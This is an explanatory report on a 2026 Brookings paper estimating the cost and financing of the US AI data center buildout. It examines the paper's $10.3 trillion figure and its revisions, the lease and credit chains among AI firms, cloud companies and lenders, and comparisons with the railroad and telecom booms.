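# The 2026 Brookings paper "Financing the AI Buildout" and the question of a 2027 cash shortfall at OpenAI and Anthropic

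## What is the Brookings paper, and who pays for AI data centers?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers on which companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. The computers contain graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and they need heavy electrical and cooling equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout*, a 2026 Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate and finance at Columbia Business School, examines how the United States will pay for these buildings and who loses money if AI earns less than expected. He projects about $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) each year.

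Van Nieuwerburgh measures the size of a data center by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. He estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment and one-third for the building and its power supply.

Until recently, the largest cloud and data center operators, known as hyperscalers, paid most of the cost of AI data centers themselves. In the paper, these are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Oracle. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the major AI companies covered their investment almost entirely from retained earnings (past profits not paid out to shareholders) until late 2025. Then their spending outgrew those earnings, and they turned to lenders and outside owners.

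### The paper and its versions

The figures in circulation differ because the paper has more than one version. The first full draft is dated March 20, 2026, one day after Van Nieuwerburgh presented the work in an online Princeton seminar, Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026). In that draft he put the total at $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The September 4 draft raises it to $10.3 trillion. The increase comes from a change in which projects he counted, since his estimate for a typical 200-megawatt campus (a fifth of a gigawatt) is $8.2 billion in both drafts. The September total also includes money spent by 2032 on campuses that will open later. A Columbia Business School article about the paper uses the 2.8 percent figure, so it describes the March draft.

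Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the September draft for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, a journal and twice-yearly conference of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. His talk was scheduled for the first session of the conference's second morning, September 25, with two other papers on AI, one on why the technology is so contentious and one on how it affects specialization and the boundaries of firms (Brookings, *BPEA Fall 2026 Conference*, 2026). On October 5 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit through which American economists circulate their research, issued the paper as working paper 35865, under the same title.

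The September draft has three parts. Van Nieuwerburgh first estimates the physical and financial scale of the buildout and compares it with earlier American booms in canals, railroads, electricity, highways and telecommunications. He then describes who owns the new data centers and who lends against them, using Meta's Hyperion campus as a detailed case. Finally, he examines which of these owners, tenants and lenders would bear the losses if construction ran late, or if the technology or the demand for AI fell short of expectations.

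### Following one dollar

Suppose a business pays $1 to use an AI model made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Both are frontier AI firms, meaning companies that build the most capable models and mostly rent the computing power they need. The amounts in cents below are invented, but the payments follow the usual order.

The AI firm spends 60 cents of the dollar on computing power and the rest on staff and other costs. The 60 cents go to a cloud company, usually under a compute commitment, which is a contract to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the AI firm uses it. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud, which is a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them.

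The cloud company needs 30 of its 60 cents to recover what it paid a chip maker for the servers, and 10 for electricity and staff. Another 12 cents go to rent, because it often does not own the building. The remaining 8 cents are profit.

The landlord that receives the 12 cents may be a developer, an infrastructure fund or a real estate investment trust (REIT, a company that owns property and passes most of the income to its shareholders). Often the legal owner is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate entity that investors create to own one project and borrow against it. The landlord pays 9 of the 12 cents to its lenders in interest and principal, and keeps 3.

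Some of those lenders are banks, and others are private credit funds, which collect money from investors and lend it directly, outside the banks and the public bond market. A landlord can also raise money through securitization, which means selling investors bonds backed by future rents. Ordinary savers ultimately supply money to both the funds and the bonds. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, quotes Van Nieuwerburgh telling reporters, "These risks are coming to a pension fund near you, so to speak."

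One example of this chain is the Stargate project's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses the computing power, Oracle is the cloud company and Crusoe is the developer. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that the three had planned to add nearly a gigawatt to the original 1.2 GW. They had drawn up the papers and secured the financing, but the expansion fell through for operational and financial reasons. The original campus, due in March 2026, already serves OpenAI but may not have full power until the middle of 2027.

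Delays like these hurt lenders and owners, who pay for the land, the building and the chips before money from users arrives to repay them. Investors lent $27 billion for Hyperion in October 2025, but Meta's leases on the campus don't begin until 2029. Hyperion's payment chain is shorter than Abilene's, because Meta is the only tenant and there is no outside AI firm between it and the landlord.

The first dollar can also come from an investor. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI development, puts the infrastructure planned by the largest frontier firms at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far above their current profits. When a firm's revenue doesn't cover its computing bill, it pays with investors' money, and the cloud company receives the same 60 cents. The cloud company's income can therefore look healthy for some time before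 users pay enough to support it.

Each party in the chain depends on the one before it. Lenders care so much about who the tenant is because of counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of a contract cannot pay. The hyperscalers have investment-grade credit ratings, meaning that rating agencies judge them unlikely to default. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote the March draft, and he judged that they could not have supported large infrastructure loans alone. When they rent computers from a hyperscaler, they in effect also get the benefit of its credit standing.

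If the tenant's promise to pay rent does not satisfy the lenders, they can ask for a further guarantee. One kind is a backstop, a stronger company's promise to pay if a weaker one does not. Another is a residual value guarantee, which Meta gave for Hyperion. If Meta leaves and the asset then sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta covers the shortfall. Such guarantees cost nothing when signed, and some stay off the guarantor's balance sheet.

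Lenders also watch leverage, the share of an asset's value that debt finances. If a landlord puts $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans into a $10 billion data center, leverage is 80 percent. If the building then loses a fifth of its value, the landlord's stake is gone and the lenders bear any further loss. Van Nieuwerburgh puts typical leverage on the buildings and power equipment at 70 to 80 percent, well above what the hyperscalers' own accounts suggest.

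### Profit, operating cash flow and free cash flow

A company can report a profit and still run out of money. For example, an imaginary cloud company buys $500 million of servers at the start of its first year and expects them to last five years. Each year, customers pay it $300 million, and it spends $120 million on electricity, rent and staff. It pays no tax or interest.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
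|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 300 | 300 |
| Running costs | −120 | −120 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **180** | **180** |
| Servers bought (capital expenditure) | −500 | 0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−320** | **180** |
| **Profit**, after 100 a year for wear on the servers | **80** | **80** |

Operating cash flow is the cash that the business brings in during a period, before any spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. That spending is called capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. To calculate profit, accountants instead spread the $500 million over the five years the servers are in use, deducting $100 million a year as depreciation.

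In its first year, the company earns $80 million in profit but is $320 million short of cash. It has to cover the gap from savings, shareholders or lenders. If the servers last the full five years and customers keep paying, the later years make up the shortfall. If the servers are obsolete after three, the company has taken in $540 million of operating cash on a $500 million purchase, and most of the $80 million yearly profit it reported came from overestimating how long the chips would last.

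Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the hyperscalers' combined capex will pass $800 billion in 2026 and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, making their combined free cash flow negative.

OpenAI and Anthropic are in a different position, because a firm that rents its computers has little capex of its own. It pays for the chips through its cloud bill, an operating cost that lowers both profit and operating cash flow. The risk is that this fixed bill grows faster than the firm's income. For example, an AI firm might owe $200 million next year for computing power it has committed to buy. If it has $30 million in the bank and expects $150 million from customers after paying its other costs, it is $20 million short unless investors have already promised more.

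A firm hits a cash-flow wall when its payments due exceed its revenue, cash and committed funding, so that it must raise money, renegotiate its contracts or cut back. The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic will hit such a wall in 2027 does not appear in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft and needs to be checked separately against the two firms' finances.

### What Van Nieuwerburgh claims

He argues that the projected buildout would be larger, relative to the economy, than any of the earlier American infrastructure booms he compares it with. He also argues that the hyperscalers can no longer pay for it alone, and that as they turn to leases, joint ventures and private credit, the companies that use the computers less often own them or bear the financial risk. In his view, the risk that AI demand falls short remains when a company moves a data center into a separate financing vehicle. The move shifts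 part of that risk to other people, adds debt at the level of the individual building, and makes it harder for an investor or a regulator to see who would bear a loss. He calculates that the industry would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 for investors to earn a 10 percent return.

The second claim has support from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In January 2026, two months before the first draft, it published a bulletin called *Financing the AI boom* (2026), which also forecasts a shift from operating cash flow to debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing part. The bank judged that the risks to the financial system and the wider economy "appear moderate", provided AI firms meet high expectations for their earnings.

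Van Nieuwerburgh does not predict a crash. "These developments do not imply that financial distress is imminent," he wrote in the conference paper, which Schneider (2026) quotes in the Reuters article *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. He added that strong growth in the use of AI and steady improvement in the models could fill the data centers and produce stable income. But if expectations changed, uncertain demand, fast-changing technology, construction delays and high debt would make the change costly. In March he had called it premature to conclude that the sector posed a systemic risk (a risk to the financial system as a whole) of the kind that past credit booms did.

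He was gloomier when he spoke to reporters before the conference, saying that an oversupply of data centers would come "sooner or later", as in every real estate cycle, and that prices would then collapse. He based the prediction on the history of property markets and gave no date for it. The two positions are compatible, since a future glut doesn't mean there is distress now.

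## How does the paper arrive at $10.3 trillion?

Van Nieuwerburgh works out what one AI campus costs and multiplies by the capacity he expects companies to build. He then allows for rising costs and for money spent by 2032 on campuses that open later. The amount of capacity affects the total most, but it is much less certain than the cost of a campus, which is the most certain of these numbers.

### The cost of one campus

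His standard campus draws 200 megawatts (MW). Running continuously, it would use about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. The building costs $11 million per MW, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add $0.4 billion. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, which brings the total to $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

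The equipment figure matters most. In *Data Centers*, the slides for his March seminar, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) assumed that 70 percent of the campus's capacity would go to GPUs and related equipment at $40 million per MW. For the 200 MW campus, that comes to $5.6 billion. GPU servers account for $3.9 billion of this, the network that links them for $0.8 billion, and data storage, ordinary processors, racks and assembly for the rest.

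In the September draft, Van Nieuwerburgh counts racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. The campus draws 200 MW, of which about 167 MW reaches the computers and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads. A current Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, they cost $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion of the $5.6 billion for other equipment. The result is sensitive to the rack price, and at $5 million per rack, a gigawatt would cost about $47 billion.

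Outside estimates are close to Van Nieuwerburgh's, and most are a little higher. Visual Capitalist (2025), a publisher of data graphics, put the cost of a typical 250 MW AI data center at about $12 billion including equipment, or $48 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 183 GW would cost $8.8 trillion before inflation, compared with $7.5 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price.

Other estimates cover only the building and its power supply, for which he allows $13 million per MW. MSCI, a financial data company, calculated that the sale of most of Meta's Hyperion campus to the investment firm Blue Owl implied a price of just over $15 million per MW. That is a price agreed between investors, so it may include more than construction. PwC's *Property Type Outlook* says only that development costs can exceed $10 million per MW. The property consultancy Knight Frank expects 60 GW of AI capacity to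 cost between $676 billion and $780 billion to develop, according to *AI boom to demand $1.6 trillion by 2030 with power shortages*, a summary by the news aggregator AllMind AI. That is $11 million to $13 million per MW, which is too little to include the chips. Together, these figures make $41 billion per GW a reasonable, perhaps slightly low, estimate for 2025.

### From one gigawatt to the total

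Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 GW of new US capacity by 2032 and another 118 GW after that. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 GW costs $7.5 trillion.

That sum uses 2025 prices, but he assumes that the cost of a megawatt rises 4 percent a year. At that rate, a gigawatt that costs $41 billion in 2025 would cost about $54 billion in 2032. He explained the assumption in *The $10 trillion question*, a 2026 Brookings podcast about the paper. The financial news site Wallstreetcn published a Chinese transcript in an article by 许, *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

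If companies built the 183 GW at an even pace over the eight years, rising prices would add about $1.1 trillion. The remaining $1.7 trillion would then be spending by the end of 2032 on the 118 GW that opens later, because companies pay for land, construction and some equipment in advance.

| Part of the total | Calculation | $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 183 GW at 2025 prices | 183 × $41 billion | 7.5 |
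| Rising costs | 4 percent a year, even building pace | 1.1 |
| Early spending on a further 118 GW | Remainder | 1.7 |
| **Total, 2025–2032** | | **10.3** |

The split between the second and third rows is approximate because it depends on when construction happens, and later construction takes place at higher prices. Spending so far suggests a late peak. The hyperscalers' capex was just over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026. If those sums were the whole US buildout, the other six years would have to average $1.5 trillion each to reach his total. The comparison is rough, since hyperscalers also spend abroad and on things other than AI, while the figures leave out spending by developers and neoclouds.

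If construction proceeds at an even pace, raising or lowering yearly cost growth by one percentage point changes the total cost of the 183 GW by about $0.3 trillion. Adding or removing 10 GW changes it by nearly $0.5 trillion.

In March, Van Nieuwerburgh used a simpler calculation, multiplying 200 GW of planned capacity by $41 billion per GW to get $8.2 trillion. He kept the price at its starting level for the whole period and included no spending on campuses that would open afterward. The September draft has less completed capacity, which alone would have lowered the total by $0.7 trillion, but rising prices and early spending on later campuses more than offset that.

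He has since lowered the total by more than a trillion dollars, although finished capacity rose slightly. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), published on October 22, his updated central case has nearly $9 trillion of investment over the same eight years and 188 GW in operation by 2032. It allows for cancellations and downsizing among announced projects and leaves out later proposals. At the same prices and an even pace, 188 GW alone would cost about $8.9 trillion, so the new total seems to include little or nothing for campuses that open after 2032.

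### The share of GDP

The $10.3 trillion total averages about $1.29 trillion a year over eight years. That equals 3.63 percent of GDP if US GDP averages roughly $35.5 trillion a year over the period.

The same spending would be a smaller share of a faster-growing economy. In 许's transcript, Van Nieuwerburgh says the share is about 3.5 percent if GDP grows 5 percent a year in current dollars (3 percent inflation plus 2 percent real growth), and about 3 percent if AI raises productivity so much that real growth reaches 4 percent. The second figure looks slightly low, because with the same dollars, the same inflation and spending spread evenly over the years, the share would be nearer 3.3 percent. Either way, he is right that one percentage point of growth makes little difference.

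The March draft also assumed 5 percent growth and had a share of 2.8 percent. The larger dollar total therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise to 3.63 percent, and slower economic growth accounts for about a tenth of a percentage point. The October total of nearly $9 trillion would be about 3.2 percent of GDP on the September path.

### Whether companies will build 183 GW

The projected 183 GW is more than three times the roughly 57 GW of data centers the US had in September. McKinsey's interview *What the real estate industry needs to know about data centers* gives the whole world's capacity at the time as about 60 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the buildout would "double the electricity consumption of the entire U.S. residential sector", which could mean that it would use twice as much electricity as American homes do now, or that it would use the same amount as they do. His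 figure for one campus fits the second reading better, since 183 GW is 915 campuses, which together would use as much electricity as about 156 million average households.

Reuters nevertheless called 183 GW a conservative estimate, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026). The figure is below the total for all the projects developers have announced, but it could still exceed what they finish.

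For the March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh took his capacity figures from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, which combines commercial lists of data centers with maps of power lines and fiber networks. The lab counted about 50 GW in operation, 36 GW under construction and 200 GW planned. The capacity under construction was about a fifth of what he now expects companies to finish by 2032.

Companies can easily announce plans and later change them. For example, OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe planned an expansion at Abilene that fell through. Even the size of a real project can be ambiguous. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides, Hyperion is a 2 GW campus that could eventually grow to 5 GW. At $41 billion per gigawatt, counting 5 GW instead of 2 GW adds about $120 billion to the national total.

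The asset manager Janus Henderson estimated that projects with a realistic chance of getting power by 2030 total about 85 GW of new capacity. That is roughly 60 percent of what utilities have signed or committed to supply for AI, and about 10 percent of the pipeline quoted in the financial press, which implies a pipeline of around 850 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh's 301 GW (the 183 and the 118 together) is far below that, but his schedule is much faster than Janus Henderson's. At an even pace, 183 GW by 2032 means about 137 GW by the end of 2030.

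If completions stayed as far behind his schedule as Janus Henderson's count implies, about 113 GW would open by 2032. That would cost about $5.4 trillion, or 1.9 percent of GDP a year, plus whatever companies had spent on unfinished campuses. The two counts may not cover exactly the same projects, so these figures illustrate how much the pipeline matters and are not a rival forecast.

One of his own March slides is also hard to reconcile with 183 GW. It shows US data center electricity use growing 15 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. If that growth continued to 2032, consumption would reach about 2.7 times its 2025 level, whereas adding 183 GW to 57 GW would more than quadruple capacity. Capacity and consumption can grow at different rates, for example if new data centers stand partly empty, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

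Limited supplies of power and chips could hold construction back. Van Nieuwerburgh says connecting a site to the grid takes four years on average, so a campus that applies in 2029 would typically miss the 2032 cutoff unless it generated its own electricity. In March he acknowledged that shortages of advanced chips and other parts might prevent some of the expansion. A shortage would lower the investment total, though it might raise the value of existing data centers.

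The cost also depends on what kind of data centers companies build. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh priced all 200 GW of planned capacity as AI training campuses, although the laboratory's map covers data centers in general. Knight Frank, as summarized by AllMind AI, expects AI to account for 27 GW of more than 110 GW worldwide in 2028, or about a quarter of the work data centers do. New American projects surely lean more toward AI than the world's existing stock does. But if the pipeline includes many sites for ordinary storage and business software, $41 billion per gigawatt is too high for those sites.

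### Replacing the chips

The estimate could also be too low, because chips wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the $10.3 trillion as spending on new campuses and does not list replacing their first chips as a separate cost.

Equipment costs about $28 billion per gigawatt, so building 183 GW at an even pace means installing around $640 billion of it each year, at 2025 prices. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh put the equipment's economic life at roughly five years. On that assumption, owners would have to replace the chips from 2025, 2026 and 2027 by the end of 2032, at a cost of about $1.9 trillion. In the October update he used six years, which reduces the cost to $1.3 trillion.

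According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, faster GPUs displace existing ones every two or three years. If owners replaced everything after three years, the bill by 2032 would be about $4.5 trillion, since the earliest campuses would be on their third set of chips. That is an extreme case, because an older chip can still do less demanding work after a better one appears, and an owner who expects weak demand can leave it in place or switch it off. Equipment lifetime also affects how much revenue the buildout needs, and Van Nieuwerburgh does include it in that calculation.

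### Watts, computations and the rebound effect

Aaron Klein, the Brookings senior fellow who interviewed Van Nieuwerburgh for the podcast, raised a different objection, asking why an AI campus should cost more each year when computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

The price of a megawatt of equipment can rise while the price of computing falls, because a megawatt measures the power the equipment draws, not the calculations it performs. A new generation of chips may cost more per rack than the one it replaces but do far more calculations per watt, which makes each calculation cheaper.

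This doesn't determine how many megawatts anyone will need. If chips became twice as efficient and people wanted the same amount of computing, power demand would fall from 183 GW to about 92 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh replies, in 许's transcript, that people will want more computing. When computing gets cheaper, AI companies train larger models and users ask more questions. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is strong enough that greater efficiency increases total use of the resource.

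Whether more efficient chips lead to more data centers depends on the size of the rebound. If chips become twice as efficient per watt and people then use 50 percent more computing, power demand falls by a quarter. If they use twice as much computing, power demand stays the same. The efficiency gain leads to more data centers only if computing use more than doubles.

Van Nieuwerburgh and Klein offered anecdotes to support a strong rebound. A developer told Van Nieuwerburgh that the line of possible uses for AI was 12 miles long. Klein recalled a banker whose bank expected to save money by letting customers check their balances online instead of by telephone. Each check became cheaper, but customers checked so much more often that the total cost rose. These anecdotes show that a rebound can happen, but not how strong it will be for AI.

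He was more cautious on this point in his March slides. He presents the 12-mile line there as part of the industry's optimistic case, and later warns that companies heavily subsidize AI use and that most accounts are free. He asks how much demand there would be if users paid more than it costs to supply the computing. He also lists developments that could make today's data centers obsolete, including big gains in chip efficiency and small models that run on phones and other local devices.

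Developers already know that chips improve, and their plans presumably allow for it. Better chips would undermine the 183 GW forecast only if they improved faster than developers expect, or if demand grew less in response than they expect. For now, the strongest evidence for the forecast is that companies plan to build on this scale, though this evidence would also weaken the most if they cancelled those plans.

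### Other forecasts of total spending

Most published forecasts are lower, though few cover the same years or the same things. Brown cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Van Nieuwerburgh also uses in the paper. *Building the Backbone of AI* (2025) is by Brookfield, an investment company that finances AI infrastructure. The venture capitalist Tunguz takes his figure from research by the investment managers J.P. Morgan, Western Asset and PIMCO. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, bases three growth scenarios on earlier technologies, and its figure below is for the most aggressive one.

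| Forecast | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | US AI data centers, power and equipment |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October, in EconoTimes | Nearly $9 trillion | 2025–2032 | The same, without later proposals |
| Brookfield | Over $7 trillion | Ten years from 2025 | AI data centers, power, computing and related assets |
| Tunguz | $5 trillion | Through 2030 | Data center expansion |
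| Knight Frank, in AllMind AI | $3.2 trillion | By 2030 | All data center spending |
| Morgan Stanley, in Brown | $2.9 trillion | 2025–2028 | Computing capacity for the largest technology companies |
| *The AI Power Surge* | Up to $2.35 trillion | By 2030 | Data centers for generative AI |

Different end dates explain part of the gap, since Van Nieuwerburgh includes two more years than the forecasts that end in 2030 and four more than Morgan Stanley. His yearly average is also higher, at about $1.3 trillion in the September draft and $1.1 trillion in the October update, compared with roughly $0.7 trillion for both Morgan Stanley and Brookfield.

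Some of the smaller forecasts now look too low. In August 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated spending of $2.9 trillion from 2025 through 2028, with $1.3 trillion for data centers and $1.6 trillion for the equipment inside them. If the hyperscalers spend as much in 2026 as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, they will have spent more than $1.2 trillion of that by the end of the year. The remaining $1.7 trillion or so would allow almost no growth in yearly spending in 2027 and 2028. On the other hand, Knight Frank's forecast of worldwide capacity implies an increase of about 16 GW a year between 2025 and 2028, while Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft requires an average of 23 GW a year in the United States alone.

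## Is this boom larger than the railroad, highway and telecom booms?

Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that AI spending will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year, a larger share than in any of the five American booms he compares it with. That is 1.6 times the railroad average and more than three times the telecom average. He rounded the railroad comparison down when he told reporters that "it's 50% larger than the second-largest", according to Brown.

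He uses a share of GDP because dollar totals from different centuries are hard to compare. For *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, he gave Stateline reporter Henderson (2026) a railroad total of $4.3 billion for 1870–1890, or about $173 billion in today's money. The AI total is about 60 times the adjusted figure, but the American economy then produced only about $10 billion a year, so railroads took up a large part of it.

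The table shows the March draft's averages next to the autumn averages. The autumn figures for railroads and telecom come from EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), and the other historical figures come from 许's transcript of the podcast.

| Boom | March draft, % of GDP a year | Autumn, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Not included | 0.66 |
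| Railroads | 2.4 (1865–1890) | 2.24 (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1 (1905–1925) | 0.5 |
| Highways | 1.6 (1956–1973) | 1.1 |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8 (1996–2003) | 1.10 (1996–2003) |
| **AI (2025–2032)** | **2.8** | **3.63** |

AI's lead over railroads rose from 17 percent in March to 62 percent in September, then fell to 44 percent with the October update. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives AI's share as 3.22 percent, in line with that update. Most of the movement comes from changes in the AI forecast, because the railroad figure barely changed.

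### Why the historical figures changed

The figures for the smaller booms changed more. The electrification figure fell by more than half, from third place among the historical booms to last. The highway figure fell by almost a third, and the telecom figure rose by more than a third.

Both versions of the telecom figure cover 1996–2003, so the revision must come from what he counted or whose data he used. Capital spending by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 (about 0.6 percent of GDP) to a peak of $121 billion in 2000 (about 1.2 percent), then fell sharply. The autumn figure, an eight-year average of 1.1 percent, is too high for those companies alone, so it probably also includes other firms' networks or equipment.

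Van Nieuwerburgh's two highway figures also seem to include roads that their label doesn't cover. In 1991 the government put the final cost of the whole interstate system at about $129 billion. Even if it had spent all of that by 1973, its spending would have averaged only 0.9 percent of GDP, and both of the highway figures are higher.

For railroads, he dropped the years 1865–1869. If that was his only change, railroad investment in those years must have averaged about 3 percent of GDP. That seems high, because companies laid track more slowly then than in the next two decades, so he may have changed the data too.

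Electrification is the hardest boom to define. An estimate could include only power plants and power lines, or also the wiring and electric motors that factories bought to use the new power. A narrower definition could explain the drop from 1.1 to 0.5 percent.

AI investment is also hard to measure. According to a July 2026 Federal Reserve note, economists have to infer it from several sources, each with gaps in coverage. Epoch AI, for example, adds up data center construction, networking equipment and US spending on computers above its earlier trend. Its total measures money already spent, while most of Van Nieuwerburgh's total is a forecast.

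These uncertainties don't affect his ranking of AI above the smaller booms. The highest figure for those booms in either version is 1.6 percent, less than half of AI's 3.63 percent. The comparison with railroads is much closer, and its result depends on the method he uses.

### A forecast against completed history

The railroad average covers 21 years, including a long depression in the 1870s, while the AI average covers eight years of almost uninterrupted growth, most of them still in the future.

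Relative to the economy, the railroad boom was larger in total than the AI boom would be by 2032, but AI spending would be concentrated in fewer years. The yearly shares of GDP spent on railroads between 1870 and 1890 add up to 47 percent, while those for AI would add up to 29 percent by 2032.

A fairer test would compare AI with the best eight years of railroad building. Van Nieuwerburgh told Klein on the Brookings podcast that railroad investment exceeded 4 percent of GDP in some years. If the best eight years averaged 3.63 percent, the other 13 would have averaged 1.4 percent, which is plausible for a period that included a depression. Railroad investment in its best years may well have matched the AI forecast.

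The Columbia Business School article about the paper is therefore wrong to describe AI's 2.8 percent average as larger than the railroad boom at its peak. Other writers avoid this mistake by comparing peaks. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, Tunguz ranks booms by their highest single year, using railroad data from the economist Melville Ulmer's 1960 history of investment in transportation and utilities. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted in Willison (2025), estimated in July 2025 that, as a share of GDP, AI data center spending was around 20 percent of the railroad peak.

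The hyperscalers' capex came to about 1.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and is projected to reach about 2.5 percent in 2026. This rough measure suggests that AI has already passed the telecom average and has only just reached the railroad average. For AI investment to average 3.63 percent over the full eight years, companies would have to sustain a little over 4 percent from 2027 through 2032, a level the railroads reached only in individual years.

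Current data center construction is well below the pace required by Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast. Henderson, using Census Bureau data, found that annual spending on construction had more than doubled in two years to $85 billion. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $11 million per megawatt for the building, that pays for about 8 GW a year, while his forecast requires 23 GW. The census figure may leave out some of the costs he includes, but probably not two-thirds of them.

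According to EconoTimes, he assumes that developers will never complete 227 GW, or 43 percent of the capacity in his model. But he still forecasts a boom that runs until 2032 without a bust, whereas the averages for railroads and telecom both include one.

### Tracks without trains

The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and railcars, which Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged in the podcast may make it slightly too low. The omission also makes the comparison uneven, because his AI figure includes chips, which are roughly to data centers what locomotives were to railroads.

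The ranking reverses if the AI figure also excludes computing equipment. Buildings and power supply make up a little under a third of the cost, or about 1.15 percent of GDP a year. That is about half the railroad figure and close to the autumn figure for highways, which excludes cars and trucks.

Adding the trains to the railroad figure makes less difference. Railroads would match AI's 3.63 percent only if the trains had cost 62 percent as much as the tracks, bridges and stations combined, which is implausible. AI therefore remains ahead if both figures include the machines, but falls behind if neither does, because machines make up an unusually large part of AI spending.

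### How long the assets last

A railroad's roadbed can last more than a century, and its rails for decades. Fiber cable typically works for 25 years or longer. Highways need regular resurfacing, but the routes, bridges and earthworks remain. AI equipment lasts only five or six years on Van Nieuwerburgh's assumptions, and nobody yet knows what a used GPU is worth, according to Chicago Booth's article.

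Kedrosky wrote that "these are not railroads," mainly because data centers need frequent new hardware to stay profitable.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that chips lose their value evenly over five years, data center buildings and power equipment over 30, and railroad track and stations over 40. If spending is the same each year, the AI investment will have lost about half its value by the end of 2032, compared with about a quarter for the railroads by the end of 1890. If all investment then stopped for ten years, about 17 percent of the AI money would still be in usable assets, compared with almost half of the railroad money.

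The buildings, substations and grid connections would last longest. New grid connections take years to get, so an existing one could be valuable even to a later owner with no interest in AI. But the buildings may not suit later chips. Van Nieuwerburgh warned in March that changes in power density, cooling and networking could make today's data centers expensive to upgrade.

### What followed the railroad boom

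In the few years before 1873, American railroads laid about 33,000 miles of track, much of it in places with few people and little freight. They paid for it largely with bonds. The Northern Pacific, one of the most ambitious railroads, planned to run from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast, and the Philadelphia banker Jay Cooke agreed to sell its bonds. Too few investors bought them, and Cooke's bank failed in September 1873.

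The failure set off a financial panic. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, and lenders stopped buying railroad bonds, so companies that needed new loans to repay old ones ran out of money. More than 100 railroads went bankrupt, and the depression lasted five years, according to Tiarsmith.

The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, and its bondholders had to accept preferred stock in place of their bonds. The company resumed construction and completed its line in 1883. It went bankrupt again in 1893, during another panic that put about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage under court-appointed managers.

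Many of those who lost money were in Europe. Mark Higgins, who wrote a book on American financial history, told Henderson that most railroad capital in the 1800s was foreign. He said that after each crash, Americans bought the distressed railroads and profited because they knew which ones were good. Owners of busy, established lines could also do well. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who controlled the New York Central, died during the depression with an estate that Tiarsmith puts at $95 million to $105 million.

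The trains kept running through most of these bankruptcies because a court could replace a railroad's managers and reduce its debts without closing the line. Construction also recovered, and the network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to more than 160,000 in 1890. It carried grain, coal and manufactured goods for generations after the original investors had lost their money.

### What followed the telecom boom

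Telecom companies in the late 1990s also expected very fast growth. Executives at WorldCom, a long-distance and internet company, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it more than twelvefold in a year. In 1998, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko examined the data with Kerry Coffman and found that traffic was doubling about once a year.

Even though traffic doubled every year, it grew far too slowly to fill the fiber that companies were laying. Engineers also found ways to send more wavelengths of light through each strand, so each cable could carry much more data than its builders had planned. When the sector crashed, only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use. Prices for network capacity collapsed, but the companies still owed what they had borrowed.

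Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. It had hidden its losses by recording billions of dollars of ordinary network costs as capital expenditure, which let it spread those costs over future years and report a profit. WorldCom's shareholders lost everything, and most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.

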